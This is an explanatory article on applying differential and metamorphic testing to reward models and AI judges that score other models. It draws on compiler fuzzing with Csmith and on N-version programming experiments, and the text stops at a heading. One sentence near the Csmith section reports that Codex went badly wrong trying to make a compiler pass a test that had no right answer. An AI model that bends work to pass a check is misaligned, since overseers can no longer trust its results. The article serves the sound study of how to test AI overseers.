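# Differential testing for finding errors in reward models and AI judges

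## Reward models, AI judges and the problem of checking them

Differential testing is a way of finding errors in a program when nobody knows in advance what its output should be. The tester gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and checks whether their outputs differ. Software engineers developed the method for compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. It may also suit AI models that score the work of other AI models. Developers use these scores to train and choose AI systems, so scoring errors matter, but they are hard to find because there is seldom a trusted answer to check a score against.

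Two types of model do most of this scoring. A reward model is a model trained on the preferences of people or other AI systems to give an answer a numerical score. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. "Overseer" here means either of these, or any other monitor whose verdict on another model's output somebody acts on.

### What the scores are for

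Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike the points in a game, which follow fixed rules, a reward model's scores are learned estimates of what people like. If those estimates are systematically wrong, training pushes the language model towards the mistake.

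Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to show a user (best-of-N sampling). AI judges score answers on many benchmarks of open-ended writing, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong, and developers use those scores to help decide which version of a model to release.

The number itself comes from comparisons. The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked as chosen and one as rejected; such a pair of answers is a preference pair. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

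P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5. The exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a person prefers a is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice, so it is 0.20 if the person chose a and 1.70 if the person chose b.

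The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten to both leaves the probability at 0.82, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself, and a 12 from one reward model does not indicate a better answer than a 2 from another. Two reward models can be compared by which answer each ranks higher or by their probabilities, but not by their raw scores.

The recipe is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a general-purpose reasoning model, describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state into a score, which the report calls a proxy for quality. Other reward models are closer to judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which first write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from it. With AI judges, the wording of the request can also change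 the verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges with two prompts, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a rating of each answer alone, and reported the result from whichever worked better for each model.

### Testing without an answer key

Testing a program usually means running it on an input and checking the output. The check needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right, such as a specification, a table of known values or an expert. Often there is no oracle. Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist, described a class of "non-testable" programs, which people had written "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

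In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey several decades of attempts to cope with this. They define the ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, but say it is unknowable in all but trivial cases. Real oracles can be unsound, meaning they accept some wrong behaviour, or incomplete, meaning they reject some correct behaviour. When no automatic check will do, a person has to look at each output, which is slow and expensive. The oracle problem is the lack of an oracle that is both correct and affordable.

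Reward models fit Weyuker's description fairly well. Developers train them because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so there is no formula to check the models against. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) lists why language models in general are hard to test: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have several valid responses, small changes of context alter the result, and the same input can give different outputs. He also notes that even paid labellers may disagree on what a correct output looks like.

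### Why labelled pairs are only part of the answer

The usual check is to collect preference pairs with trusted labels and count how often the reward model ranks the right answer first. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used collection, with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%.

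These benchmarks are useful. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidate answers on a range of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose. But the benchmark's coverage is thin, with 183 mathematical prompts and 160 that test precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter u. Frick, Li and colleagues present a larger collection in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, with 16,038 human preference pairs and a further 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. A larger set helps, but any fixed set tests only the situations that its builders thought of or happened to sample.

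The labels also contain errors. For the 475 factual prompts in their benchmark, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each answer's accuracy, kept the label if both agreed, and spot-checked the results. For another 495 prompts, which test whether answers stay on topic, they produced bad answers by altering the prompt and verified the method rather than every case. These two groups make up just over half of the benchmark. Requiring two models to agree is sensible, but it doesn't remove a wrong label when both make the same mistake. Human labels avoid that problem but are affected by taste and carelessness, and the Bradley-Terry model treats human choices as only a noisy reflection of how good the answers are.

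Benchmarks are also prone to overfitting. Once one is public, developers choose data and settings that raise the score, whether or not the reward model gets better at anything else. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the newer benchmark than on *RewardBench*, but this is weak evidence of overfitting because the new questions are harder and random guessing earns half the score. A stronger sign is that the two benchmarks agreed less about outside developers' models than about models that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which they read as possible "metric capture" of the older test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores went with worse results in the language models trained with them. Researchers also openly use benchmark cases for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026)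 uses 500 cases from the newer benchmark to improve a judge's instructions and tests on the remaining 1,263. That is proper practice, but the test cases come from the same source as the tuning cases, so a judge tuned this way may do less well elsewhere.

A reward model can earn a high benchmark score legitimately and still fail to improve the language model it is used to train. In 17 RLHF runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, while some top scorers did not help at all because they came from a different model family than the model being trained.

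### Two ways round the missing oracle

Differential testing does without an oracle by comparing the outputs of several programs that should agree. McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after several years of using it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator writes random test programs, several compilers process each one, and a script sets aside every program on which the results differ. Very few tests produce a difference, but a computer can run millions of them, and people need to examine only the ones that do. The bugs found this way included a compiler that treated the constant 1.1 as false and another that rejected the legal expression 1 == 1 == 1. Csmith, a later generator of random C programs, applied the same method on a larger scale.

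McKeeman was frank about what a difference does not settle. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. A difference also does not identify the culprit, and most of the bugs he found were in the compilers that Digital was using for comparison. Somebody still has to decide who is right. That person, or model, is the adjudicator. (N-version programming, a relative of the method, dispenses with the adjudicator and takes the majority output as correct.)

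Metamorphic testing needs only one program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers throw away the tests a program passes, although those tests can be used to build new ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network. If every connection runs both ways, though, swapping the start and destination must give the same distance, so a program that reports two different distances has a bug.

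*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the textbook example of the sine function. For every angle, sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Suppose a program returns 0.2079 for 12° and 0.2097 for 168°. The tester knows that at least one of these is wrong without looking up either value. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this one, which states how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) writes it as an implication, in which a certain relation between the inputs requires a certain relation between the outputs. A test fails when the first relation holds and the second does not. Passing doesn't show that the program is correct, since a program that returns zero for every angle also satisfies the sine relation.

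### One preference pair, tested both ways

In this example, a tester has two answers to the prompt "How many days did February 1900 have?" Answer A is "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 1900." Answer B is "29. Four divides 1900, so it was a leap year." A is correct, but the tester does not know this. The scores below are invented.

| Overseer | Score of A | Score of B | P(A preferred to B) |
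|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Reward model Y | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.23 |

X ranks A first and Y ranks B first. The answers contradict each other, so one of the two models has ranked a wrong answer first, and the pair goes to an adjudicator who can look up the calendar. If both models had ranked B first, the comparison would have missed the error, because differential testing cannot detect errors that both models share.

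The metamorphic test uses only X. The tester rewrites B without changing what it claims: "The answer is 29 days. Because 1900 can be divided evenly by four, it counted as a leap year, and February therefore had an extra day." The relation is that rewording an answer should not change which answer ranks higher. Suppose X gives the longer version 1.5, which puts it above A, although the short version ranked below A. Whichever answer is right, X has ranked one of the two pairs wrongly, so the tester can detect the error without knowing the right answer. An even simpler test for an AI judge is to show it A and B in the opposite order and see whether it still picks the same answer.

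Both tests can also raise false alarms, meaning that they flag a disagreement or a broken relation that wasn't caused by an error in the tested system. If the question about February is replaced with a request for a birthday greeting, and one answer is warm while the other is short and funny, two reward models may well rank the answers differently, and it would be odd to call either ranking an error. False alarms are common in tests that involve language. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models doing tasks such as question answering, and on average 18% of the tests broke their relation. The researchers inspected 937 of these violations by hand, and according to Terragni, about 62% were real errors. In the rest, the rewriting had changed the meaning, the outputs differed but were both acceptable, or the automatic comparison of the outputs was wrong.

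Finding a real error does not identify its cause. Testers call the underlying defect a fault and each wrong output it produces a failure. Chen and colleagues give a small example of a program that looks up a number in a sorted list. Because of one mistyped digit, it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it returns the right position for 25 but reports that 18 and 40 are missing. The single fault causes two failures, but a test that searched only for 25 would not reveal it.

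In X's case the failure is a misranked pair about February 1900. The fault might be a general tendency to score longer answers higher or something specific to dates, and one pair cannot show which. In ordinary software a failing test leads the programmer to a line of code, but with a language model, as Terragni notes, the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Collecting more failures does not help by itself, because random testing keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it, so a thousand misranked pairs may come from a thousand faults or from only one.

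## Comparing C compilers on random programs

C compilers suit differential testing unusually well because a written standard specifies what each program should do, and several teams have independently built compilers to it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known experiment, which used a program generator called Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs over three years.

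Some of these bugs made the compiler crash, which is easy to notice. Wrong-code errors are harder to detect, because the compiler finishes normally but the program it produces computes the wrong result. Ubuntu Linux shipped with a version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, that had such a bug. When it compiled a short function testing whether 1 is greater than 255, with the two numbers stored in slightly different types, the resulting code returned true. That error is obvious to a reader, but nobody could work out the right answer by hand for a random program thousands of lines long, so the researchers compared the results from different compilers instead.

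### From a grammar to a vote

Csmith builds its programs from a grammar, a set of rules for which constructs may appear where. It first creates some data types, then starts on a single top-level function and fills it in piece by piece. At each point it makes a weighted random choice among the constructs the grammar allows there, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call. If the choice breaks a limit, for instance on how deeply statements may nest, Csmith chooses again. When a statement needs a variable, Csmith either picks an existing one or creates one. When it generates a call to a function that doesn't exist yet, it writes that function before going on.

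The finished program runs the top-level function, combines the final values of its global variables into one number, called a checksum, and prints it. A wrong value in any of these variables will almost always change the checksum.

A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares their checksums. Suppose the executables from compilers A and B print 5D21, while the one from compiler C prints 90E7 (invented values). Only one checksum can be right, so at least one compiler has a bug, and C is the suspect by majority vote. The script can also compare one compiler with itself at different optimisation levels, which control how much the compiler does to make the program fast. About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never finish, so the script stops them after a time limit.

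Yang and colleagues used the vote only to decide where to look for bugs. Before reporting a bug, they manually checked the program on which the compilers disagreed.

### Giving each program one meaning

Csmith is about 40,000 lines of code, and most of its complexity comes from the requirement that every program it generates have exactly one meaning under the C standard. Otherwise, two correct compilers could produce different checksums for the same program.

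C99, the 1999 version of the standard, leaves room for this in several ways. It has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among options and need not choose consistently. In the call f(a(), b()), for example, either a or b may run first, and if both change the same variable, the result can depend on the order. C99 also has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, for which it imposes no requirements at all. This small program would cause a false alarm:

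```c
#include <limits.h>
#include <stdio.h>

int grows(int n) { return n + 1 > n; }

int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", grows(INT_MAX));
}
```

INT_MAX is the largest number an int can hold, usually 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it overflows, and C leaves signed integer overflow undefined. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, works through a function that tests whether n + 1 is greater than n in *A Guide to Undefined Behavior in C and C++*. A compiler has to be right only where the behaviour is defined, and there n + 1 is always greater than n, so an optimising compiler can replace the whole function with the constant 1. Another compiler may keep the addition, which on common processors wraps round to the most negative integer, so the program prints 0 when n is INT_MAX. The outputs differ although neither compiler has a bug. Under the standard, an undefined operation makes the entire run meaningless,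 so one overflow anywhere in a huge program would make its checksum worthless.

Csmith avoids some of these behaviours by following fixed rules, such as giving every variable an initial value and never writing recursive functions. For others, it analyses the program while writing it, tracking where each pointer may point and which variables each expression reads or changes. It then discards any fragment that would be unsafe. Where analysis is not enough, it adds checks to the test program, such as small functions that check for overflow before doing the arithmetic. These checks had to be written carefully, because several existing libraries for safe arithmetic relied on undefined behaviour themselves.

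Loops are hard to check because code that is safe on the first pass may not be safe on the second. For example, if a loop writes through a pointer and then sets that pointer to null, the second pass writes through a null pointer. Csmith repeats its analysis whenever it finishes generating a loop, and deletes code from the end until the whole program is safe again.

McKeeman had checked for undefined behaviour only after two compilers differed. His system then regenerated the program with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the test if a check failed. Yang and colleagues say this caught only a small part of C's undefined behaviour, too little for finding bugs automatically.

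Correct compilers can still give different results on a Csmith program, because C99 leaves another 114 matters, including the size of an int, to each implementation. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic programs that depend on none of them, so they compared only compilers whose target machines handle these matters in the same way.

It can also be hard to tell whether a program has one meaning. In a blog post, *C Puzzle*, Regehr presented a short program that two C analysis tools accepted as well defined. But GCC and Clang (the LLVM project's C compiler) both produced code that printed 1 at a lower optimisation level and 0 at a higher one. Regehr asked readers whether he had found bugs in the two compilers or in the two analysis tools. Some replied that the program was undefined, and others that the C standard contradicted itself.

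Undefined behaviour can also return after the test, when the tester shortens the program. Large programs find more bugs, and in one experiment those averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes in a day. But compiler developers ignore reports based on random programs that large, so the tester must cut the program down to a few lines that still show the difference. The automatic tools available in 2011 introduced undefined behaviour as they cut, so Yang and colleagues had to shorten some programs by hand.

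### What the tests found

Yang and colleagues reported bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another, and the commercial compilers did both within a few hours. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, by a rough estimate that included salaries and machines.

Most of the reports went to two open-source projects, 79 to GCC and 202 to LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority, reserved for bugs that block a release. The totals depend partly on where the researchers spent their time, so they don't show that LLVM was the worse compiler. The researchers concentrated on these two because both teams responded to reports, and LLVM's team often fixed a bug within hours. Quick fixes matter in random testing because a common bug hides rarer ones until someone fixes it.

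The table shows where the bugs were. The front end of a compiler reads the source code, the middle end improves the program in an internal form called an intermediate representation, and the back end produces machine instructions.

| Part of the compiler | Bugs in LLVM | Bugs in GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | 10 | 0 |
| Middle end | 75 | 49 |
| Back end | 74 | 17 |
| Unclassified | 43 | 13 |
| Total | 202 | 79 |

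The most common cause was a faulty check on whether an optimisation was safe. For example, a compiler may shorten "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b" if a is less than b, because the second test then covers the first. One version of LLVM wrongly applied this to "x equals 0, or x is less than −3". It compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293, so it treated 0 as the smaller one and dropped the first test. As a result, the condition became false when x is 0, when it should be true.

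CompCert was a partial exception. Its developers had written a computer-checked proof that its central parts preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found six wrong-code errors in it, all in front-end code that the proof did not then cover. Two other bugs came from a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated instructions containing numbers too large to fit, but the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the mistake. The main developer extended the proof, partly in response. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no further wrong-code errors. They never found middle-end bugs in CompCert, although they found them in every other compiler.

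Other compilers improved too. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive compiler versions, LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for about 7.5% of them and LLVM 2.8 for about two in a million. Some of that improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the later figure is a better measure of how LLVM handles Csmith's kind of program than of how it handles C in general. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or unions, for instance. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a later generator that found more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

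Csmith is still in use. Regehr (2026) debugged Claude's C Compiler, which was written by an AI, after it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. He searched for bugs with YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new Csmith programs. Regehr still expects it to contain more basic bugs outside the part of C that the two generators cover. Reducing one of the programs introduced undefined behaviour, which left the test with no right answer, and Codex went badly wrong trying to make the compiler pass it.

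### Whether compilers make the same mistakes

Differential testing depends on the compilers making different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They contrasted this with Knight and Leveson's finding of many coinciding errors among independently written programs. They hypothesized that most compiler bugs lie in the code that works on the intermediate representation, and that these representations differ greatly between compilers. A mistake in handling one compiler's representation would then have no exact counterpart in another's. The table fits this hypothesis better for GCC, where most of the bugs are in the middle end, than for LLVM, where 75 of 202 are.

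The researchers acknowledged that they could not have detected an error shared by every compiler, because the checksums would all have matched. They inferred that such errors are unlikely because they had not seen even two compilers produce the same wrong result. That inference is reasonable for the programs they tested, but three cases from outside the study suggest its limits.

In July 2011, within weeks of the paper's publication, Regehr (2011) sent a message titled *split vote!* to a mailing list, asking C experts to settle a tie. GCC and a research tool called KCC gave one answer on a test, while Clang and Intel's compiler gave another. Adding CompCert and Microsoft's compiler made it three against three. In a blog post about the case, *Split Vote*, Regehr thought that one side was wrong, which would mean that three compilers shared an error. A reader replied that C99 was ambiguous about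 the type of one expression, in which case the program had no single meaning. GCC, KCC, Clang and Intel's compiler had all run with optimisation off, so the disagreement probably came from different readings of the standard. Differences between compilers' intermediate representations offer little protection against misreadings.

In 2010 Regehr had found a clearer case with a program he wrote by hand. *C Compilers Disprove Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the program, which searches for positive whole numbers up to 1,000 such that the cube of one equals the sum of the cubes of two others. There are none, so the search should run forever. Clang and the compilers from Intel, Sun and the Open64 project all removed the loop, and the resulting programs printed that the theorem had been disproved. GCC kept the loop. Regehr considered the removal a serious error, though some readers argued that a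 compiler may delete a loop that has no visible effect. Either way, the four compilers behaved the same way because their developers had apparently made the same decision about what C permits.

Compilers can also share a fault because they share code. In *The problem with differential testing*, Cuoq (2013) wrote a program to find cases where rounding a product twice gives a different result from rounding it once. Such cases are common, but the program found none when compiled with either GCC or Clang, because both had reduced the comparison to a test of whether a value differed from itself. Cuoq noted that the two compilers on his machine seemed to use the same LLVM back end, so a single bug may have caused both failures. Comparing their outputs would have shown no difference, and it would have been wrong to count them as two independent votes.

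### Why JavaScript engines are harder to compare

The method works less well on JavaScript engines, which run a web page's code in the browser. Their shared specification leaves more room for choice and changes often. A web post, *Some differences between JavaScript engines*, lists 13 differences that random testing found between the engines of Firefox and Safari. Its writer did not know which of them were bugs. A reader identified a right answer for only three. For most of the rest, he thought the specification allowed either result or did not settle it. When converting a tiny fraction to base 16, for example, one engine gave a long string of digits and the other gave 0, and both were acceptable.

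In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues used differential testing to find wrong-code errors in GCC but not to test Firefox's JavaScript engine. JavaScript engines behave differently on many of the features most prone to bugs, so a tester cannot simply leave those features out. For JavaScript, they relied on other checks, such as whether compiling and then decompiling code gives back the original.

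A JavaScript engine usually has both an interpreter, which executes code step by step, and a compiler, which speeds up the parts that run often. *Jit-Picking* (Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2022) ran each test program twice in the same engine, once with the compiler on and once with it off. Both runs should behave identically, even where another engine would be free to behave differently. This exposed 32 previously unknown bugs across the three major engines, but the comparison cannot reveal an error that an engine's interpreter and compiler share.

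### Four conditions for the method

Csmith's results rested on four conditions, which C compilers largely meet and AI judges may not:

1. The programs under comparison implement one specification. Someone has to have written it in enough detail to settle a disagreement, and the standards committee had done that for most of C before the testing began.
2. Each input has a single correct output. C does not guarantee this, so Csmith's developers had to build it into the generator.
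3. The implementations are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Compilers normally are. Bernhard and colleagues had to modify the JavaScript engines to suppress random behaviour, which would otherwise have caused false alarms.
4. Faults in different implementations do not coincide. A tester can make this more likely by choosing compilers that share no code, but cannot confirm it by comparing outputs.

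## Twenty-seven versions of one program: do independent builders make the same mistakes?

Differential testing misses an error when all the implementations give the same wrong output, so it works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Designers of safety-critical software rely on a similar assumption when they use N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the output that most of them give. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

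Some engineers wanted to make testing cheaper by running two versions of a program on a huge number of inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever the two agreed. Earlier experiments had also relied on agreement, so they could not have detected an error that both versions made. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions written independently also fail independently.

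### A million tests against a trusted program

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18. They all wrote in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program is part of a simplified anti-missile system. It reads points that represent radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For each input it must produce 241 true-or-false results, ending with the launch decision.

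Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each one, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th, "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's, or if it stopped with an error.

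The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was wrong on just under 1%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Three or more failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed on two of them.

### How many coincidences to expect

Independent programs also fail together now and then, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, independence implies:

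P(no version fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = the sum of pᵢP₀ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

When failures are this rare, the last probability is close to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all 351 pairs of versions, which can be calculated from the published failure counts. The 27 counts add up to 18,962. Squaring that total, subtracting the squares of the individual counts and halving the result gives 127.7 million. Dividing by the million tests gives 127.7 expected coincidences. This slightly overcounts tests on which three versions fail, and the exact formula gives about 127. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment, gives the same number.

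The observed count was therefore about ten times the expected count. The gap is much wider for tests where three or more versions failed together, because if failures were independent, we would expect less than one such test in the million.

The z statistic expresses the excess in standard deviations. Under independence the standard deviation is about the square root of 127, or 11.3, so z is (1,255 − 127) / 11.3, or roughly 100. Knight and Leveson report 100.51, which implies an expected count nearer 126, an immaterial difference. They would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for any z above 2.33.

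Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than the overall figure suggests. Version 3, from Virginia, and version 20, from Irvine, failed together on 325 tests. If their failures had been independent, their failure rates would imply about two. Version 7, from Virginia, failed 71 tests, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, also failed all of them.

Comparing all 27 versions would still have exposed every failure that the gold program exposed, because at least 19 versions were right on each test. Comparing only two or three risks missing some failures. Voting also helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) puts the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three that votes. That is about 17 times lower, but it would have been about 600 times lower if the versions had failed independently. *Modelling software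 design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### The missing 180 degrees

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle point. Both angles mean that the points lie on a line, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second version failed, so did the first.

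Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor grasp of geometry. The specification doesn't explain it, because the condition that the points lie on a line has only one meaning, and they had already rewritten the document to remove ambiguities that came up in the earlier experiment. A shared university doesn't explain the pattern either, since in their preliminary analysis every common fault involved versions from both universities. Experience didn't prevent shared failures. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience, but that participant's program still failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student who had none.

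Programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail together on only eight tests. Conversely, the researchers found that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input.

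About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that compilers and testing tend to catch unusual mistakes and leave common ones. An older experiment on a reactor shutdown program fits the second suggestion. According to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), 12 of the 104 faults in that experiment came from the specification, a frequent source of common faults. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification.

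### Why hard inputs produce joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how joint failures can arise without any contact between programmers. They imagine everyone who might write the program. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those people whose version would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If two versions come from people picked at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the probability of a joint failure:

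E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one version, so if versions failed independently, the probability that two both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and defeat half of all programmers, while the other 99% defeat one programmer in a thousand.

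- The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599.
- Independence predicts joint failure with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036.
- The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.0025.

Two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost all of these joint failures occur on the hard inputs. An input that makes one version fail is probably hard, so a second version has about a 42% chance of failing on it too, compared with 0.6% on an input picked at random.

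Taking a majority vote among more versions makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs that most programmers mishandle. If 60% of programmers mishandle an input, a single version is wrong with probability 0.60, the majority of three with probability 0.65, and the majority of five with probability 0.68.

The model assumes the versions all come from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended it to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The excess is then the covariance of the two functions. It can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than under independence. Bishop describes a pair of faults in two reactor protection programs that behaved this way. One fault could only produce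 a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two programs never failed together.

These formulas are more useful for explaining joint failures than for predicting them. A real project has only a few independently written programs, and measuring θ for even one input would take a large number of them, as Littlewood and colleagues point out.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA): John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in their reply.

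Avizienis called the development a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened the programs for the experiment. Their versions also failed far less often than the versions in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

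The critics also said their own experiments had given different results. In a UCLA study of flight-control software, programmers wrote six versions, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. This is a strong answer, because different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, had since tested independence on 20 programs from another project and also rejected it.

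Avizienis and Lyu thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in their own study. Knight and Leveson thought the longer specification allowed less diversity because it prescribed the algorithms.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure matters more for differential testing. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any two failures on the same test. Two programs that are wrong in different ways would still disagree, and a tester would notice. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no correct majority has failed anyway. They also reported that voting separately on each of the 241 results had given the same outcome. This suggests that versions that failed together were usually wrong about the same results, so comparing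 them would have missed the error.

Bishop, who belonged to neither side, gives the critics some support. He counts eight similar faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment and only two in each of two later experiments with stricter procedures. But these had fewer versions, six and twelve, so two programmers had fewer chances to make the same mistake.

He also suspects the anti-missile problem was close to a "worst case", because its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR. An OR is true if any of its inputs is true, so a wrong value for one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Suppose two versions independently get one condition wrong, with probabilities a and b, and the other conditions are all false on a fraction q of inputs. The visible failure rates are then aq and bq, and the joint rate is abq. If the visible failures were independent, the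 joint rate would be abq². Joint failures are therefore 1/q times as common as they would be under independence, or ten times if q is one tenth, even though the programmers made no mistake in common. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs offered little scope for such masking and still failed together.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. On a million tests, 48 versions produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric: many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure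 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 other programming problems, three-version votes achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

### Why compilers seemed to behave differently

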